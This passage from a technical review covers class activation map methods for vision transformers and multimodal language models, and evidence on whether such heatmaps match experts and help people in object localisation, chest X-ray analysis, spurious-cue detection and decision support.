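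However, TS-CAM displays the class map multiplied by the class token's attention to each patch, averaged over all heads and layers. Suppose two patches have class-map scores of 3 and 1, which average to a logit of 2, and attention weights of 0.1 and 0.6. The displayed values are 0.3 and 0.6, so the second patch looks more important, although the first contributed three times as much to the logit. The average also includes the class token's attention in the last layer, which cannot affect the prediction because the network doesn't use that token's final output.

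Still, the multiplication greatly improved object localisation. The table shows the percentage of images for which each map gave an acceptable box when the researchers supplied the correct class.

| Map, on the same small transformer | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores only | 18.3 | 46.0 |
| Attention only | 73.0 | 54.7 |
| Product, as displayed by TS-CAM | 87.8 | 67.6 |

The unmultiplied class map, which splits the score exactly, was the worst at finding objects. Gao and colleagues found that the final patch tokens resembled one another, so their scores barely separated the object from the background. *CAPE*'s results on a Swin Transformer are consistent with this. TS-CAM is clearly better for drawing boxes, and it also beat the 59.0 per cent that CAM reached with VGG-16 on ImageNet. The unmultiplied map explains the prediction more accurately, even though it looks worse.

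### Prompt-CAM: one attention map per class

A class token has one set of attention weights for all classes. *PROMPT-CAM* (Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues, 2025) gives each class its own token. It starts with a pre-trained ViT, usually DINO, and keeps all its weights frozen. In the main version, one learned vector per class, called a prompt, is added to the input of the last layer. Other learned prompts, not tied to any class, enter the earlier layers and adapt the network to the task.

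Each class prompt collects information from the patches through attention. The model takes the dot product of the prompt's output z_c and a learned vector w, which all classes share, to get the logit S_c = w · z_c. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy. To explain a prediction, a separate map for each attention head shows how strongly the predicted class's prompt attends to each patch. One head may highlight a bird's orange belly and another its black wings.

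To find which attention heads matter, the researchers replace one head's attention with equal weights for all patches and recompute the class score. They then equalize the heads' weights one by one, starting with the least important head, until the model misclassifies the image. The remaining heads show which features the model needed for a correct prediction.

### Does the displayed attention determine the prediction?

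Chowdhury and colleagues argue for their design with a simplified layer that has one head and no other operations. An ordinary ViT would then compute

S_c = Σⱼ a(j) (w_c · vⱼ)

where a(j) is the class token's attention to patch j. If every vⱼ contained the same information about the whole image, the logits would be the same for any attention weights, and the attention map would explain nothing. Prompt-CAM instead computes

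S_c = Σⱼ a_c(j) (w · vⱼ)

Here only the attention differs between classes. If every patch had the same value, all the classes would get the same score, so the model has to attend to different patches for different classes.

Even in this simplified layer, each patch's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by w · vⱼ, so a heatmap of attention alone can mislead. Suppose a prompt gives weights of 0.3 and 0.7 to two patches for which w · vⱼ is 5 and 0. Their contributions are 1.5 and 0, but the heatmap is brightest over the second patch, which contributed nothing. Mapping the products instead would correct this.

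In the real layer, the displayed attention strongly influences the prediction but does not determine it. The layer adds the prompt itself to the collected information before applying a non-linear network, so two classes with identical attention can have different scores. The prompts can also attend to one another. The researchers use this to compare two species by feeding in only those two prompts, which changes the scores and the ranking of the heads. Flattening a head gives better evidence than the map alone because it measures an effect on the score.

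In one example, researchers removed the red wing patch from a photograph of a red-winged blackbird. Prompt-CAM no longer highlighted that spot and classified the bird as a bronzed cowbird, which shows that the patch affected the classification of that photograph.

On 200 bird species, Prompt-CAM scored 0.61 on the insertion test and 0.09 on the deletion test, compared with 0.52 and 0.16 for Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM maps explained a different classifier, a linear head on the same frozen network, so part of the difference may come from the classifiers.

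The researchers tested whether the maps highlighted the right body parts by giving people lists of traits from experts, such as "orange belly". Participants found 60.5 per cent of the traits in Prompt-CAM's maps, compared with 39.1 and 30.4 per cent for two prototype networks, TesNet and ProtoConcepts. This test is more lenient than measuring overlap with annotated parts, since a blurred patch near the belly might count.

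The design reduces accuracy. The table compares it with a linear head on the same frozen DINO network, in per cent.

| Images | Linear head | Prompt-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| 525 bird species | 98.1 | 97.4 |
| 200 bird species | 78.6 | 71.9 |
| Dogs | 82.4 | 77.0 |
| Pets | 92.4 | 87.6 |

The losses of about five to seven points on three datasets are larger than the "slight" drop the researchers describe. Unlike Rudin, they consider some loss unavoidable when a model must rely on visible local traits. In examples that only the linear head classified correctly, the distinguishing trait was hidden or badly lit, and they suggest the linear head used body shape or background instead. A biologist studying traits may accept this trade-off more readily than someone who only needs the species name.

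### When a phrase replaces the class

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. It scores how well an image matches a phrase by the cosine similarity of their vectors, and this score replaces the class logit. The phrase's vector replaces the class weights, so a user can request a map for any description. CLIP's image encoders combine positions through attention instead of plain averaging, so the score can't be split exactly into a contribution from each position, as it can in CAM.

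gScoreCAM adapts Score-CAM to this setting. It uses gradients to select the most promising channels, masks the image with only those channels and measures how well each masked image matches the phrase. This saves many runs, but it keeps Score-CAM's problem of unusual masked images. Eshghi and colleagues also point out that explanations of CLIP depend on the text prompt. A map for "a dog" and one for "a pet on a sofa" explain two different scores, so a published map needs its exact wording.

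Other models, such as BLIP, let the words of a caption attend to image patches. Weighting each word's attention by the gradient of the image-caption matching score produces one map per word. Wall and colleagues found that the choice of word and layer could change these maps substantially.

### Token Activation Map: explaining one generated word

Multimodal language models place image tokens and text tokens in one sequence and generate an answer word by word. At each step, a linear layer gives a score to every entry in the vocabulary. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, use that layer's weights wᵢ for the generated word i in place of class weights:

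Aᵢ(p) = max(0, wᵢ · f(p))

where f(p) contains the final features at image position p. This looks like CAM, but the model computes the word's score from the features at the latest text position, not from an average over the image. The final features at the image positions come too late to affect the answer. The map shows where the image features resemble the word, so it is not a split of the word's score.

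Earlier words complicate the map. In one caption, the plain map for "fork" also highlighted the plate, because "plate" appeared earlier in the sentence. Token Activation Map, or TAM, estimates this interference by averaging the maps of the prompt and all earlier words:

Eᵢ(p) = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ Aⱼ(p) / Σⱼ rᵢⱼ

The weight rᵢⱼ measures how closely the features of earlier word j match the vocabulary weights for word i. It is zero if the two words are identical, so that a repeated word does not erase its own map. TAM then subtracts s·Eᵢ from Aᵢ, choosing s to minimise the sum of squared differences. Finally, it removes isolated bright spots with a filter that favours the middle values in each 3 by 3 block, and sets negative values to zero.

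Suppose the map for "fork" is 3 over the plate and 4 over the fork, while the interference map is 4 over the plate and 1 over the fork. The best s is 16/17, or about 0.94. Subtracting the interference map scaled by s leaves −0.8 over the plate and 3.1 over the fork, so only the fork remains after clipping (ignoring the filter).

Li and colleagues call this step causal inference, but it doesn't involve changing the image or the text and observing the effect. If the model recognised a blurry fork partly because it lay beside a plate, the plate would be evidence for the fork, but TAM would remove it from the map.

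The researchers tested the maps on image captions. For nouns, they measured overlap with object outlines. For function words such as "the", they measured how much of the image stayed below a brightness threshold, because they assumed these words have no visual evidence. The table gives results, in per cent, for Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights.

| Map | Overlap for nouns | Background for function words | Combined score |
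|---|---|---|---|
| CAM-style map | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| With subtraction only | 22.41 | 69.03 | 33.84 |
| With filter only | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 |
| TAM, with both | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |

The subtraction alone mostly cleared the maps for function words but barely improved those for nouns. The two steps worked much better together. On seven models from three families, TAM raised the combined score on this dataset by 5.5 to 11.0 points.

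These scores measure plausibility, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that a masking test wouldn't work because hiding part of the image changes the generated text. A test could keep the original words fixed and measure how masking changes the probability of one word, although doing this for every word and region would take a lot of computation. Until someone runs such a test, TAM is better supported as a way to locate what a word refers to than as an explanation of why the model produced it.

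### Diffusion-CAM: explaining words generated together

Some newer multimodal models generate an answer by starting with masked positions and filling them in over several rounds, many at a time. *Diffusion-CAM* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts Grad-CAM to these models. It replaces the class score with the sum of the final scores for selected answer words, and computes the gradients of that sum at an intermediate layer. The features must come from a round in which the network's sequence still contains all the image tokens. For the LaViDa model, only the first round qualifies. The rest of the calculation follows Grad-CAM.

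Because the model does not write from left to right, Diffusion-CAM has no earlier words to subtract. It instead subtracts interference from words that recur in the answer, along with extreme activation values. It assumes that these repeated words are usually function words such as "a", which could fail when an answer names the same object several times. Three other steps filter noise, treat strong and weak areas differently, and dim the background.

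Zuo and colleagues report better localisation and background suppression than earlier methods on two captioning datasets. Their contrast measure compares average brightness inside and outside the object, so the dimming step can improve it directly. For example, with a background threshold of 0.4, the step reduces a value of 0.2 to 0.1. Dimming makes the picture clearer but adds no information about the model.

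### Reach to current multimodal models

The TAM experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights from the Qwen2-VL, InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-1.5 families, which are old by current standards. Li and colleagues left out very large models because of hardware limits. TAM needs no backward pass, so size alone should not prevent its use on larger models with public weights. For closed models, only the developer has access to the internal features that these methods require.

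Activation maps are harder to interpret when a model writes long reasoning before its answer. Suppose a model reads a gauge, writes "40" in its notes and repeats the number in its answer a page later. It may have copied the second "40" from the notes without using the image again. TAM's image map could still highlight the gauge, because the method deliberately does not subtract the map of an identical earlier word. TAM also shows how strongly each earlier word relates to the current one, which could alert a user to the copying. To find out whether the image still affected the second "40", someone would have to change the gauge while keeping the notes fixed.

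## Whether the maps match expert judgement and help people

People use class activation maps to find an object or a lesion, to catch a classifier that relies on the wrong cue, or to make better decisions with a classifier's help. A map that works well for one of these purposes can still fail for the others.

### Finding objects without boxes

CAM often highlights a bird's head and misses its body. Many later methods try to fix this by hiding parts of the image or its features during training, so the network has to respond to the rest. They seemed to make steady progress. By 2019, the share of images given both the right class and an acceptable bounding box had risen from 49.4 to 62.3 per cent on photographs of 200 bird species, and from 43.6 to 48.7 per cent on ImageNet.

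Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argue that this progress was largely an illusion. The methods were supposed to learn from class labels alone, but researchers had chosen settings, such as how much to erase, by checking results against known object locations, sometimes those of the test images. Papers therefore differed in how much of this forbidden information they used.

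The threshold for drawing a box also made comparisons between methods misleading. Suppose CAM gives a bird's head, body and tail the values 1, 0.5 and 0.15, and a later method gives them 1, 0.7 and 0.3. With the usual threshold of 0.2, only the later method's box includes the tail. But both maps rank the three parts in the same order, and with a threshold of 0.1, CAM's box would include the tail too. The usual score was also higher for methods that simply classified images better.

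Choe and colleagues prove that class labels alone cannot always determine where an object ends, so tuning without any boxes may not work, although it would seem fairer. A threshold separates object from background only if every part of the object is at least as strongly associated with the class as every part of the background. Suppose 70 per cent of the patches showing lake water come from photographs of ducks, but only 50 per cent of the patches showing webbed feet do, because geese and gulls also have webbed feet. Even a perfect map of these associations would score water above feet, so any threshold low enough to include the feet would also include the lake. Adding photographs of lakes without ducks would help by weakening the association between water and ducks.

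The researchers therefore tuned every method on the same annotated images. They tried 30 random settings for each combination of method, network and dataset, and scored the maps without relying on a fixed threshold. CAM averaged 63.8, and the best of five later methods beat it by 0.2 points. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), an extended version with a better box measure, found that none of the five beat CAM on average. The table gives results from that version, averaged over three network designs. The scores are the rate of acceptable boxes for ImageNet and pixel-level precision for the other two datasets.

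| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blob in the centre of every image | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| CutMix, the best of the five later methods | 62.2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| A network trained on the annotated images | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |

The network in the last row learned directly from the annotated images that the other methods used only for tuning. On birds and OpenImages, one or two such images per class were enough to beat CAM. Training on the boxes is probably the better choice for anyone who has a few and only wants to find objects. CAM compared well with pixel-gradient methods, even after the researchers smoothed those methods' maps. On OpenImages it scored 60.5, compared with 57.5 for Integrated Gradients, the best of them.

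Real users may have no bounding boxes. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that localisation became significantly worse when they chose models using only class labels and set the threshold from the image. When they used substitute boxes that needed no manual annotation, the results were close to those with manually annotated boxes.

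### Finding disease in medical images

Expert-drawn outlines of disease are expensive, so medical researchers often use heatmaps to locate it instead. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods, including Grad-CAM, on two public collections of chest X-rays. The first has 10,675 images, with outlines of any pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung), and the second has 14,863 images, with boxes around signs of pneumonia.

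The researchers treated each heatmap as a pixel-by-pixel prediction of where the disease was. They scored it by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. As a baseline, they averaged the outlines or boxes from the training and validation images into one fixed picture and used it for every patient.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
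| The fixed picture | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| A network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Grad-CAM was statistically no better than the fixed picture of where the disease usually is on pneumothorax, and scored below it on pneumonia. XRAI, which groups pixel-level attributions into regions, located disease best and beat the fixed picture on both tasks. But its maps were less clearly tied than Grad-CAM's to what the network had learned. After the researchers replaced all the network's weights with random numbers, XRAI's maps still resembled the original ones more than maps of different X-rays resembled each other. Grad-CAM passed this test.

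Maps also varied between networks. The researchers trained the same design twice on pneumothorax and compared the two sets of maps by structural similarity, where 1 means identical. Grad-CAM maps scored below 0.5, while maps from two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.98. The low score may not be a fault in Grad-CAM, since two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence. Still, retraining the software could change which area a doctor sees highlighted on the same X-ray.

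Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heatmaps with radiologists' outlines. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. A separate group outlined the same findings, which showed how closely experts agree. Of the seven heatmap methods tested, Grad-CAM on a DenseNet generally did best. The researchers measured its overlap with the first group's outlines and its hit rate, or how often the brightest pixel fell inside an outline.

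On average, Grad-CAM's overlap was about a quarter lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29 per cent lower. The comparison left out findings that the network had missed. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76 per cent lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, but 56 per cent higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, perhaps because the borders are so vague that experts draw them differently. Even the radiologists' best average overlap, for enlarged hearts, was only 0.72.

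Grad-CAM did worst on small, elongated or irregular findings. Its grid had 14 by 14 positions and the X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each position spanned more than 140 pixels. The network was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and wires, ranking a random image with a device above a random one without 97 per cent of the time. Yet the brightest pixel in the Grad-CAM map lay on the device in only 36 per cent of cases.

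Saporta and colleagues say they could not tell whether the network or the heatmap method was at fault. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma, suggests that it is sometimes the network. On the researchers' own photographs, most maps highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, in line with medical criteria. On images from other sources, the networks were less accurate and the maps no longer matched those criteria. Saporta and colleagues likewise found that Grad-CAM's overlap was higher when the network was more confident, though the correlation was weak (0.29).

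Three-dimensional scans may be even harder. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 maps from a 3D ResNet without knowing which method had made them. Only 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to its core.

Maps built into the classifier can match expert judgement better. Djoumessi and Berens found this for SoftCAM with a lasso penalty on retinal scans, though they compared separately trained networks.

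A map's agreement with experts and the highlighted region's influence on the model need separate tests. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, in their recommendations for software that analyses tissue slides. They argue that clinical trust requires both "causal validity", meaning that changing a highlighted region changes the prediction, and "causability", meaning that the explanation helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding.

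### Catching a classifier that relies on the wrong cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a model's reliance on a wrong cue. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

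The researchers checked that each network had learned its cue by adding the cue to images that lacked it. If the prediction switched to the associated class more than 85 per cent of the time, they called the network spurious. If this happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue and class, they called it normal. They then compared the two kinds of network in three situations:

- **The user knows the cue and looks at images that contain it.** Heatmaps from spurious networks revealed the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blurred background.
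- **The user does not know the cue and sees only ordinary images.** Maps from spurious and normal networks were too similar to expose the fault reliably.
- **The network is normal but the image contains the cue.** Heatmaps could still suggest that the network relied on it, which would cast suspicion on a sound classifier.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw pixel-level heatmaps, scores for how much the network relied on named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The researchers warned one group about possible false cues but not another. Only the concept scores helped people detect the faulty classifiers, and only when people had been warned and the false cue was visible.

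The four heatmap methods in this study all used pixel gradients, and none belonged to the CAM family. One of them, Guided Backpropagation, behaves much like an edge detector and could outline a tag whether or not the network used it. CAM might therefore produce fewer false alarms. It would do no better on ordinary images, because they contain no tag for a heatmap to highlight.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post-hoc explanations may be effective even when the cue is unknown, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. But people may not be able to see a measurable difference between a faulty network's explanations and a sound one's, and an auditor rarely has a sound copy of the network for comparison.

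Heatmaps have nevertheless exposed faults that nobody introduced on purpose. DeGrave and colleagues found that COVID-19 classifiers were using the left-right markers on X-rays. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (Bent, Houliston and colleagues, 2026) used explanations to study how networks find seals and outline whales and dolphins in aerial photographs. The researchers traced some false detections to the background or to misleading shapes, which helped them decide what further data to collect.

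The X-ray markers were easier to catch than a cue like the blurred background. They were visible, sat in one place and had nothing to do with the lungs, so a highlight over them looked wrong to anyone who knew the task. The researchers also had reason to be suspicious because the positive and negative images came from different sources. In the seal study, the false detections showed where to look. A difference in contrast between two scanners would provide none of these clues, because it affects the whole image.

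The most direct way to test a suspected cue is to add it to images or remove it and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to check their own networks. This test needs no heatmap. Heatmaps are more useful earlier, for suggesting which cues to test. They are more likely to suggest one if the user looks at errors and at images from every source, instead of a few correct predictions. Bent and colleagues also recommend summaries over a whole test set, such as how often the highlighted area falls on the animal, compared across habitats or seasons.

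### Making decisions with a map

A helpful explanation should make it easier for people using a classifier's advice to tell good predictions from bad ones. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this with nearly 1,000 participants. They compared heatmaps from Grad-CAM and BagNet, and explanations from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, two networks that explain a prediction by pointing to similar parts of training images.

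In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were in the prediction. They found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw four possible predictions for an image, each with an explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants could not rely on their own knowledge. Participants were right only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

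The second result is not surprising for heatmaps, because rescaling can make all four maps look equally bright. The 60 per cent figure is a warning about over-reliance, but it doesn't measure how much of the trust came from the explanations, since people may also believe a wrong prediction that has no explanation.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, a practice that gives unreliable answers. It also says that HIVE hid the similarity values that prototype networks use and did not follow the networks' decision process. These criticisms are fair for the ratings and for the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree results, but they matter less when people choose between four heatmaps, because that task has a right answer.

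Participants still liked having explanations, and would switch to a model without them only if its accuracy was 6.2 to 10.9 per cent higher. Experts' preferences can also be misleading. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated Guided Backpropagation highly, although it had failed earlier randomisation tests. A developer who chose a method by asking doctors which maps they liked could easily choose a bad one.

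A study of whether maps improve decisions needs a group that sees the prediction without the map. Suppose doctors are right in 70 per cent of cases on their own, 80 per cent with the prediction and 81 per cent with the prediction and a map. Without the prediction-only group, the map would appear to add 11 points when it added only one. Arun and colleagues cite a study with this comparison, in which saliency maps gave clinicians no improvement over the prediction alone. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study in which heatmaps helped people no more than similar training images did.

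The most encouraging result comes from an inherently interpretable model, the sparse BagNet of Djoumessi and colleagues, in a reader study on early diabetic retinopathy. Clinicians screened retinal photographs without AI support, with the model's prediction, or with the prediction and the regions that had contributed most evidence. Support that included the regions made screening faster and improved accuracy on difficult cases. Unlike many other studies, this one had a prediction-only condition, which is needed to measure the map's contribution because the prediction alone could improve on unaided screening. The task suits such maps unusually well, because a clinician can check whether a highlighted patch contains a lesion.

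Innani and colleagues describe a consensus on AI tests for cancer among 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology. The experts considered reliable reference labels, good performance and evidence that a tool works on new patients essential, but explainability only recommended. Innani and colleagues argue that explanations are not always required but can contribute strongly to trust, especially for new tools and high-stakes decisions. In HIVE, however, people also trusted explanations of wrong predictions, so greater trust is a benefit only if people trust the model more when it is right than when it is wrong.
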